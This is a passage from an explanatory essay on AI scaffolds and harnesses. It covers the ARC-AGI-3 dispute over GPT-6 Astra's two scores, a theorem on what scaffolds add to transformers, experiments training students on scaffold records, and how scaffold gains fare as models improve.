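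A reasoning model writes private text before it replies. The official scaffold threw this text away after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes it had sent with them, but not the plans and guesses that led to them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. A screen has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, the record could hold at most about 40 screens.

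Suppose that in the game with the blue square, the model works out on move 12 that only red squares can pass through the wall, but its reply contains only the move "right". On move 13 it has to work out the rule again from the record. By move 60, the record no longer includes the screen where the square changed colour, so the model may have to rediscover the rule by playing.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its programming assistant Codex. "Retained reasoning" keeps the private text from one move to the next. "Compaction" replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the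 average human tester scored 48%, which is well below 100% because the baseline comes from better-than-average players.

This experiment is useful because the model and the games stayed the same. But OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product. It also didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so readers can't tell which one mattered more. The scoring squares efficiency, so a tripled score doesn't mean the model played three times as well, but finishing six levels instead of one is clearly an improvement.

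The 38.3% comes from the public games and the official 7.8% from the semi-private set, so the first is not a corrected version of the second. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% directly with the 7.8% and with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is also from the semi-private set. It is unclear whether the 38.3% should be adjusted up or down to make the comparison fair. At launch, ARC Prize described the public games as much easier than the private ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the official scaffold, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the earlier description better.

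Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder reports that he ruled out scaffolds built specially for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general-purpose settings if they were not created for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer of the API (the interface through which outside programs call a company's model) could switch them on. He thought it might be unfair to run different companies' models with different settings, but found this acceptable as long as ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

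The Decoder interprets this as a concession that the official score put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The change was smaller in principle than in practice. The launch rules already allowed a model to use whatever its maker had put behind the API, even tools, because ARC Prize couldn't see what happened there. ARC Prize had excluded the model's memory only because the program that called the model had to request it. If OpenAI had put the memory behind the API and switched it on for everyone, the original rules would apparently have allowed it.

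### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize had prepared two ways to test GPT-6 Astra by the time OpenAI released it on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores come from the semi-private games. The table combines ARC Prize's descriptions with what OpenAI found in July.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
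|---|---|---|
| Notes the model chooses to write | Kept for the whole game | Kept as part of the conversation |
| Private reasoning | Not kept between requests | Kept between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read |
| Record that grows too long | Oldest messages dropped, as of July | Older material summarised |
| Advice on how to play | None | None |

ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

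| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each score column, but the first was achieved at maximum effort and the second at high effort. With both at high effort, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, a difference of 45 points. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

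With the Standard harness, more reasoning before each move made up for some of the missing memory. It also saved money because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter harness, reasoning effort made little difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% there even with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting switches off private reasoning, there was none to retain, so the high score must depend on something else, such as a fuller record of the game or better summaries. This would be worth testing, since people usually describe retained reasoning as the main advantage of the Provider Adapter harness.

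ARC Prize ran both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses and documents both in its public testing code, but several press accounts gave a misleading picture of the two tests. TNW describes the Standard harness as ARC Prize's own and the Provider Adapter harness as OpenAI's, and the programmer Simon Willison calls the latter OpenAI's "custom" harness. OpenAI designed the memory features that the Provider Adapter harness switches on, but any developer can use them, as TNW says later in its article. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, more accurately describes an adapter that manages context and preserves hidden reasoning between calls, though his headline also uses the word "custom". "Custom" suggests that the scaffold contains tricks for the games, which would make the 99.9% much less impressive.

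TNW does correct a more serious error, which it admits making itself. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although ARC Prize had tested Sol with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that harness, 62.7%. Astra improved on Sol by a very large margin even without the new memory features, so the scaffold alone cannot explain the improvement.

However, I think TNW is wrong to conclude that an assembled system scored 99.9% while "the thing on sale is a model". The API OpenAI sells includes the memory features, and OpenAI says ChatGPT and Codex use them too. A customer who follows OpenAI's advice gets something closer to the system that scored 99.9% than to the one that scored 62.7%.

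### Did the score show that Astra was AGI?

Accounts differ on what OpenAI claimed. TNW's article says that OpenAI "declared the AGI era" based on the 99.9% score, but it quotes no such declaration. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, reports that OpenAI stopped short of calling Astra AGI, and that it was Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said "AGI has arrived". Neither article is a strong source for OpenAI's position.

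ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, its co-founder, said they lacked the evidence to make that claim, according to TNW.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. If so, it has not moved the goalposts. Its reasons are also sensible. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which many real problems lack, and a test of "any skill" would have to include skills that don't involve a grid and a handful of keys.

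ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting moves and ignores the resources used to choose them. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than most people, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, which comes to about $20 a game at most.

Keeping task-specific scaffolds off the leaderboard also doesn't stop a company from training its model on games that imitate the benchmark's. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. ARC Prize tries to limit such training by testing only widely used commercial models and watching for suspicious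 changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores, but it can't inspect the training data. If Astra had been trained on thousands of similar games, testing it with a simple scaffold wouldn't reveal this, and its 62.7% would be weaker evidence of general ability than it appears.

Astra's behaviour during the games gives some reason to think it was learning them as it played. ARC Prize observed it writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan its moves. Neither scaffold included this method. Astra could have learned the general approach in training, but it still had to work out the rules of each new game.

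### Why memory differs from a supplied strategy

ARC Prize and OpenAI are now closer than the argument over scores suggests. ARC Prize accepts official scores from both the Standard harness and a company's general-purpose memory features, as long as it labels them separately, as it now does on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Its testing policy has included both setups since September. ARC Prize still leaves tools such as code execution off by default and sends scaffolds designed for the games to the community leaderboard. OpenAI asked for tests that use the same memory settings as its products, not for credit for a scaffold that explains how to play.

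ARC Prize and OpenAI still disagree about which score people should use to compare models. In its policy, ARC Prize says only that the two harnesses measure different things. OpenAI recommends relying on tests with retained reasoning and compaction, because it trains its models to work that way. A test that runs every model the same way can still suit some models better than others, just as an exam without scratch paper is harder for students used to writing out their working.

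The human baseline strengthens OpenAI's argument. The people who set it remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so comparing them with a model whose reasoning is wiped after every move does not measure how well each learns a game.

The Standard harness also has a reasonable defense. The launch prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over, so the model could have written down everything it needed. A person who knows their memory is poor will keep good notes, and deciding what to record is part of working intelligently. A low score might therefore reveal a real weakness, even if that weakness is in keeping notes rather than in working out the rules of a game.

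Memory features should be treated differently from a supplied strategy because they add no knowledge of the task. The memory contains nothing about a new game at the start, and everything added later comes from the system's own observations, actions and reasoning. A prompt such as "look for an object that changes colour, then test which walls it can cross" gives the system part of an answer that somebody else worked out. In Chollet's formula, that advice increases *P*, the system's prior knowledge. Keeping the model's own reasoning leaves *P* almost unchanged and doesn't show the system any more of the game per move, so any extra skill raises its measured intelligence.

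The memory features don't seem to supply the long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found missing in GPT-5. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of either harness suggests that Astra remembers a game after the game ends, or that it would play the same game better a week later.

Having some form of memory isn't enough by itself to score well, either. ARC Prize adapted an existing scaffold, OpenClaw, to the games and gave it memory and code tools, but it scored only 5.2% on the public set, according to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Entries there use different models, so the low score doesn't show that OpenClaw's memory was worse than the Duke team's or OpenAI's.

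The distinction is hardest to apply to scaffolds that manage memory but were designed for a specific task. ARC Prize cites the Duke scaffold as an example of a "handcrafted strategy", yet describes it mainly as a way for the model to search its own history. That makes it look like a memory, but it breaks Chollet's rule because its designers built it for ARC-AGI-3. The rule is practical for a leaderboard because what a scaffold was built for is easier to check than what it contains. However, it can exclude a harmless memory tool, or admit a general-purpose setting that its makers have quietly improved for one kind of task. Compaction might be improved in this way, because a good summary depends on knowing what will matter later, and a company could train its model to summarise grid games particularly well.

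Whose experience the memory contains also matters. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that a system using GPT-5.6 scored 100% on the public games, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% by learning from manuals GPT-5.6 had written. A manual can serve as memory for the system that worked out the game, but for Gemini it was a supplied strategy, even though no person had written it.

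## Can a scaffold give a model an ability it lacks?

The memory features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score let it build on conclusions it had already reached. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that a scaffold can do more than bring out what a model can already do. Under certain conditions, the system can compute things that its model could not compute alone, however the model was trained.

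### A route through five points

Their example is route-finding. There are five points, A to E, with one-way roads from A to B, A to C, B to A, C to D and D to E. We want to know whether a route leads from A to E. Suppose the model can only answer whether a road runs directly from one named point to another.

The scaffold runs breadth-first search, a textbook method that finds every point one road away from the start, then every point two roads away, and so on. It records which points it has reached and which of those are new. In each round, it prompts the model about every possible road from a new point to an unreached one.

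| Round | What the program asks about | Where the model answers yes | Points the program remembers reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B, A to C, A to D, A to E | A to B, A to C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B to D, B to E, C to D, C to E | C to D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D to E | D to E | A, B, C, D, E |

E is now on the list, so the program reports that a route exists. The model has answered nine questions about single roads and retained none of them. If the last road ran from E to D instead, the first eight answers would be the same and the ninth would be no. The program would then have no new points to search from and would report that no route exists.

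For a graph (a set of points and the roads between them) with *N* points, the program needs at most *N*² questions, which is 25 here. Its memory grows only in proportion to *N*, because it keeps a few marks for each point.

### What a model can't do in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the number of steps that can build on one another is the same for an input of five points as for one of five million. Theorists therefore compare a transformer with a circuit of simple gates that also has a fixed number of layers. The proof uses three classes of problems.

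- AC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length ("polynomial size"). Looking up one road is in AC⁰.
- TC⁰ circuits have the same limits but can also use gates that take a majority vote, which lets them count. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it answers immediately.
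- NL contains the problems that a machine could solve with very little memory if it always guessed right. To find a route, it would guess the next point each time and remember only where it was and how many steps it had taken.

Deciding whether a route exists in a graph is one of the hardest problems in NL, because an AC⁰ circuit can translate any other NL problem into it. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it for every graph, they could solve every problem in NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ circuits can't, but nobody has proved it.

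The theorem assumes that this belief is correct and NL is not contained in TC⁰. Breadth-first search can decide whether a route exists in any graph by calling a model that only looks up single roads. A "student", a model that receives the whole graph and must answer without the scaffold, cannot do this for every graph if it has a fixed number of layers and polynomial size. A chain of thought doesn't help if it has at most about *c* log₂ *n* tokens, where *n* is the input length and *c* is any constant.

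Such a short chain doesn't help because there are so few possible chains that a circuit could check them all at once with two extra layers. A table of the roads between 1,000 points has a million entries, so with *c* = 1, the student can write 20 symbols. If each is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million possible chains. If the chain could be as long as the input, there would be 2 to the power of a million, far too many to check this way.

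The theorem concerns graphs of unlimited size, so it doesn't predict that any particular model will fail on any particular graph. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer with *d* layers can settle the question for every graph of up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) points. That is about a thousand points with 40 layers and a million with 60. (This means that suitable weights exist, which doesn't guarantee that training would find them.)

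Still, the theorem is a good argument against the view that scaffolds can only bring out abilities the model already has. If the conjecture holds, a system can compute what its model cannot compute in one pass. But the new ability in this example comes almost entirely from the program, since the model only reads entries from a table, which the program could easily do itself. In a practical scaffold, the model does work that no simple program can do, such as judging whether one line of a proof follows from another. Combining many such judgements may also let a system do what its model cannot do in one pass, though the theorem doesn't prove this.

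The theorem also doesn't show that the added ability is general. Every problem in NL can be translated into a route question, but someone has to work out the translation before the search program can help. The program is therefore a poor candidate for general intelligence, even though it adds a real ability.

The proof doesn't depend on imitating people either. It needs a program that calls the model repeatedly and lets earlier answers determine later questions. Such a program could look for a route across a city by checking every street one block out, then every street two blocks out, which few people would do. The benefit seems to come from carrying information from one step to the next. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a related graph problem that one long chain of thought solves but a majority vote among a great many short ones does not. A scaffold that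 only counts votes among separate answers may therefore miss this benefit.

### Students trained on a scaffold's records

Gai and colleagues also tested whether real networks could learn to do what a scaffold does. They recorded a model's runs in a scaffold, trained a student model on the records, and then had the student work without the scaffold.

One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box around walls to a target. The puzzles used a five-by-five grid. The scaffold ran A* search, which keeps a queue of positions and explores the most promising first, judging each by the moves made so far and the box's distance from the target. The model only picked the two most likely moves from each position. This system solved 99% of ordinary test puzzles and 98% of a set in which long solutions were more common.

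Students of the same size as the model fell far short of this. Those that started untrained did worse than the model without a scaffold, and those that started as copies of the model stayed close to its unscaffolded level. The gap to A* search shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as student size increased, but no student closed it. With another scaffold, which tends to undo moves that make success less likely, the largest students outperformed the system they had learned from.

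The other task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four kinds, with every bracket closed in the right order. Same-size students again failed to match the move-undoing scaffold, so Gai and colleagues tried a simpler one. When a checker spots a mistake, this scaffold deletes the last four brackets and the model writes them again. The students learned to produce the delete signal themselves. The researchers tested everything on strings with the usual mix of brackets, then again after swapping which kinds were common and which were rare.

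| | Usual mix | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Model in the scaffold, with a perfect checker | 99.6% | 87.3% |
| Best student in each test | 97.0% | 68.0% |

Gai and colleagues conclude that a student model of the same size can learn a simpler scaffold. That conclusion is reasonable for the usual mix, where the model had little left to gain. On the reversed mix, the scaffold added 22 points, but the best student retained three of those points.

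These results show that small networks have trouble in practice learning to search from examples. The theorem can't explain that trouble. Recognising properly nested brackets is a TC⁰ problem, so a transformer's fixed depth doesn't rule it out in principle. The Sokoban grid stays the same size, while the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit.

The comparisons also put the students at a disadvantage, because they could not consult a checker during the test as some scaffolds could. In one version of the move-undoing scaffold, the checker estimated the chance of success from 1,000 trial runs during the test, but from only one when the system produced the training records. Those students therefore learned from a noisier version of the system they had to match.

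Writing out more steps also helped. Gai and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic problems with 20 operations, varying how many of the 20 steps each network wrote before its answer. Accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 written steps. From 19 on, the networks did as well without a scaffold as with one, even though the scaffold had the large advantage of a checker with access to the correct next step.

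### Merging 64 attempts at a mathematics problem

The most realistic experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on competition-style math problems. In the largest version of the scaffold, the model attempts a problem 64 times. It then reads the attempts in groups of four and writes a new solution for each group, repeating this step to get 16 solutions, then four, then one. This takes 85 calls to the model. There is no checker, so any improvement has to come from the model's own work.

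The model alone solved about 31% of the problems, and the scaffold raised this to 43.6%. Student models of the same size, which learned from the scaffolded system but answered in one response, levelled off at about 36%. They picked up most of the gain from small scaffolds with few calls, but not the further gain from larger ones. Adjusting more of the student's weights during training added only 2.2 points. A student with 4 billion parameters did better than the scaffolded system.

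The larger model's overtaking the system doesn't show that it had learned the scaffold's method, because a model more than twice the size would probably solve more of these problems anyway. Gai and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning, so the students lacked the long chains of thought that, according to the theory, should help most. They compared the 85 calls with a single attempt, so we don't know how a simple vote among 85 answers would have done.

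Sometimes the records are too long to learn from. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write Olympiad proofs. Versions of the merging scaffold with five to seven calls gave it no clear gain. A version with 40 calls gave a clear gain, but a typical run's record was about 1.4 million tokens long, over five times what the model can take in, so Gai and colleagues did not train a student on these records.

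### A proof-and-check loop for the Olympiad

Gai and colleagues find it puzzling that strong models gain so much from such simple procedures. One of their examples is a scaffold for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Huang and Yang (2025) describe how the scaffold works in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*.

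1. The model writes a proof. The prompt asks for rigour and tells it to admit when it has only part of a solution.
2. The model reviews the proof and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a prompt for a strict examiner, checks every step and lists the errors and gaps without fixing them.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the list and removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof and the scaffold returns to step 3. It accepts a proof that passes the check five times and gives up on one whose serious faults keep coming back.

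Huang and Yang ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search, code or other tools. With each model, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, or 83.3%, though they report about 85.7%. MathArena, which independently tests models on mathematics contests, had scored the same models at 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when each wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose its best for human marking.

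In early runs, Gemini received hints for two problems, such as a suggestion to try mathematical induction. It later solved both without hints, using more computation. None of the three models solved Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about how tiles could lie on a grid, and the loop never led it to a correct proof.

As with many scaffold results, the two methods compared may not have used equal computation. Huang and Yang repeated the whole loop as needed, and many rounds of checking could easily use more computation than 32 single attempts. MathArena later produced better evidence by running their published code on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code came out. Gemini scored 94.5% in the loop and 57.7% alone, which would have placed it third and 92nd among 434 human contestants. The loop therefore helped on new problems that needed more advanced mathematics,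 though these also asked for proofs.

In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 lost accuracy when it reviewed its own answers. In Huang and Yang's experiment, Gemini also reviewed its own work without outside information, yet its results improved. Newer models may be better critics, and the strict examiner's prompt may help, but Huang and Yang point to another cause. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always ran out while writing the first proof. The second step gave it up to 32,768 more.

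Huang and Yang describe the loop as converting "latent capabilities" into proofs. That description fits, since the model wrote every line, but the model could not finish most of these proofs in one call. Whether this kind of scaffold reveals an ability or adds one therefore depends partly on what we count as a single attempt.

### Learning to work without the scaffold

If the problem is running out of room, a model that can reason for longer may not need the scaffold. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only very short chains of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can decide whether a route exists if its chain of thought can grow with the square of the input's length. The text it has written can replace the program's memory. In the five-point example, a model could write "reached A, B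 and C", read this back, and continue from there.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that some kinds of transformer can carry out textbook algorithms with modest overhead. The number of tokens per step of the algorithm grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the problem's size.

Such proofs show that the right weights exist, but a model still has to learn them. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can and then backs up to try another. When trained on suitably chosen examples, a two-layer transformer learns to write out the search correctly, even on graphs it has never seen. The proof is for a small idealised network, so it doesn't guarantee the same for a commercial model, but it does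 rule out the claim that a transformer could never learn the kind of search that a scaffold performs.

A more ambitious goal is for the model to stop writing the steps as well. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, define internalisation as changing a network's weights so that it needs fewer steps to reach the same answers. They prove that this can work for parity, the problem of telling whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd. The network doesn't know in advance which positions count, and learning this from the final answers alone is extremely hard. If it first learns to write a running result after each relevant position, and training then removes these results one at a time, it learns to give the answer directly.

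*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which 16 of 30 positions were relevant. A four-layer network was first trained with all the intermediate results visible. These were then hidden in stages. Errors rose briefly each time, but by the end the network answered every test case correctly without the intermediate results.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because parity is in TC⁰. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute it without written steps, and the steps helped training find the right weights. For route-finding in graphs of any size, no such weights exist if the conjecture is true, so the model would still need some written steps.

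Internalisation can also make an ability narrower. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks to add up a series of numbers on a counter that returns to zero at a limit, like the hours on a clock. As the networks absorbed more of the 25 steps, they did worse on series with a different mix of numbers from the training examples. Tsilivis and colleagues think the networks may have replaced step-by-step counting with shortcuts that suited the training data. A model that has absorbed a scaffold's procedure could therefore match the scaffold on familiar tasks but do worse on new ones.

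## Do the gains last as models improve?

Training can teach a model to do part of what a scaffold does, so a scaffold that helps one model may be useless to its successor. AI researchers were copying human problem-solving long before language models existed, and their best-known attempt, the General Problem Solver, shows that a method can look general without being so.

### The General Problem Solver

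In 1959, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described a program called the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon had recorded students thinking aloud as they worked through exercises in symbolic logic. The program used means-ends analysis, a three-step method that Newell and Simon recognised in the recordings.

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick the most important difference.
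2. Find an action that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If something prevents the action, make removing the obstacle a new goal and go back to step 1.

Newell and Simon's example was a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between home and school is distance, and driving reduces distance. But the car needs a new battery, so getting one becomes the next goal. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent has to contact the shop, and can do that by telephone.

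Nothing in these steps is specific to cars or logic. By 1969, Newell and George Ernst had applied the program to eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. For each kind, however, a person had to describe the possible situations, list the actions and rank the differences by importance. In the school example, someone had to know already that distance was the difference that mattered. Harder problems also had far too many possible sequences of actions to try.

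A language model can now do much of what those people did. Nobody had to tell AlphaCodium what a lift is or which facts about it mattered. The old program's failure doesn't show that a human procedure is useless to a model that already has such knowledge. But it is a reason to check whether people or the model do the work that changes from task to task.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew a harsher conclusion from the field's history in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their knowledge of the subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a method that relies less on human knowledge outperforms the program by using far more computation. Sutton names search and learning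 as the methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper. If he is right, a fixed list of stages like AlphaCodium's is the kind of design that later methods will outperform.

But scaffolds can use more computation too. Greenblatt's thousands of programs per puzzle and the Olympiad loop's repeated revisions are both forms of search, so Sutton's argument partly supports them. It counts against the parts of a scaffold that stay the same however much computation is available, such as advice on how to approach one kind of problem.

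According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of the 2020 ARC contest solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and this approach remained dominant for three years. A bigger search could only find rules that those operations could express. In 2024, systems that trained further during the test reached 53.5%.

### How chain of thought moved into models

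Chain of thought is the clearest case of a scaffolding technique that developers later trained into models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that models solve more word problems when the prompt includes a few examples with the working written out. Google's PaLM model went from 18% to 57% on a set of school mathematics problems with no change to its weights.

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, didn't need the examples because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. In "Learning to Reason with LLMs", OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a demanding American school contest, while GPT-4o solved 12%. A very simple scaffold, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, raised o1's score to 83%, so scaffolding still helped after training had made an earlier scaffold unnecessary.

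ARC Prize sees this as the start of a trend. It says chain of thought began as a scaffold that outsiders put around GPT-3, then became an internal OpenAI project and later a product. (It credits the original research to DeepMind, but Wei and his colleagues worked at Google Brain, a separate laboratory at the time.) ARC Prize expects the best ideas from scaffold research to follow the same route if they are general enough. That is plausible, but ARC Prize offers only this one example.

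ARC Prize also says that the ideas will move "behind the model API layer", which doesn't necessarily mean into the model itself. A company can train a model to search or run a separate search program on its own servers, and customers see no scaffold in either case.

### Two scaffolds that later models caught up with

Qodo, AlphaCodium's developer, has published results for its pipeline with three later models. The percentages are for five attempts per problem, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

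| Model | Alone | With AlphaCodium | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 47% | 25 points | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 54% | 31 points | 40% |
| o1 | 55% | 78% | 23 points | 51% |

Without a scaffold, o1 did as well as GPT-4o did with AlphaCodium. Adding AlphaCodium to o1 still raised its score by 23 points.

The scaffold helped o1 less than GPT-4o by one measure and more by another. The gain fell from 31 points with GPT-4o to 23 with o1, but the share of failures that the scaffold turned into successes rose from 40% to 51%. A gain in points has to shrink eventually as a model approaches 100%, so a smaller gain isn't enough to show that the model has learned to do the scaffold's job. Qodo reported these figures for its own product, without giving the number of problems or the computation each version used.

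On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles that ARC Prize released in March 2025, later models scored well above a scaffold built on Gemini 3 Pro. The scaffold, made by the company Poetiq, had the model write a program for each puzzle and improve it repeatedly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Poetiq's scaffold reached 54% in late 2025 at about $30 a puzzle. ARC Prize had measured about 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone, at less than a dollar a puzzle.

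At about the same time, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% without Poetiq's loop. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle, less than half the loop's cost. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July.

It isn't clear that these models learned what Poetiq's loop did. Google describes Deep Think as exploring several hypotheses in parallel, so part of its success may come from a hidden search that Google runs. The models may also have been trained on similar puzzles, as ARC Prize suspects happened with both of its older tests. A developer could have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. The search that Poetiq ran during the test would then happen before it. The model would no longer need the scaffold for puzzles of this kind, but it might still need one for other tasks.

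### How much scaffolds still matter

Studies from 2026 give very different answers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. It cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran models in two scaffolds on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the problems in SWE-agent, which is built for software repair, and 34% in a generalist scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the generalist scaffold, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

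Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, then tested three models in three scaffolds on the 642 tasks they kept. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was variation from run to run. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% in every scaffold. Only the weakest model, Inkling, varied much between scaffolds, from 84.1% to 91.6%.

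Zhang and colleagues say that an experiment of this sort would refute them if it used long tasks and comparable models and found that the model matters more than the scaffold. In their own data, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The same calculation on the scores from Dan and colleagues gives a ratio of about 0.2. Zhang and colleagues could fairly object that Inkling isn't comparable to the other two models. Without Inkling the ratio is about 0.8, but both effects are then so small that the result is weak evidence for either side.

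*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that which of two models scores higher can depend on the scaffold. It tested 22 pairings of a model and a scaffold on three benchmarks. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a leaner scaffold, Claude solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, but its 19-task deficit in PI is much harder to explain that way. Both were among the strongest models available, so even a strong model's results can depend on its scaffold.

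Many smaller differences between scaffolds are probably due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome on 13% of problems, as did rerunning the same system. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 in every scaffold.

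They did find a few real effects, but these didn't all favor the same scaffold. The scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two by eight or nine points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't let the model continue answers that had hit a length limit. But OpenCode led a simpler scaffold by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hardest problems.

### Do better models gain less?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Beyond the Model* using ten models of different strengths from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. They compared OpenCode, which has specialised tools and summarises long histories, with the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

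On 300 repair tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the newest (34.3% against 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that complicated scaffolds are too hard for weak models to use and unnecessary for strong ones.

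The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the model has to recreate an entire program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models, adding 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the full set of 200 tasks.

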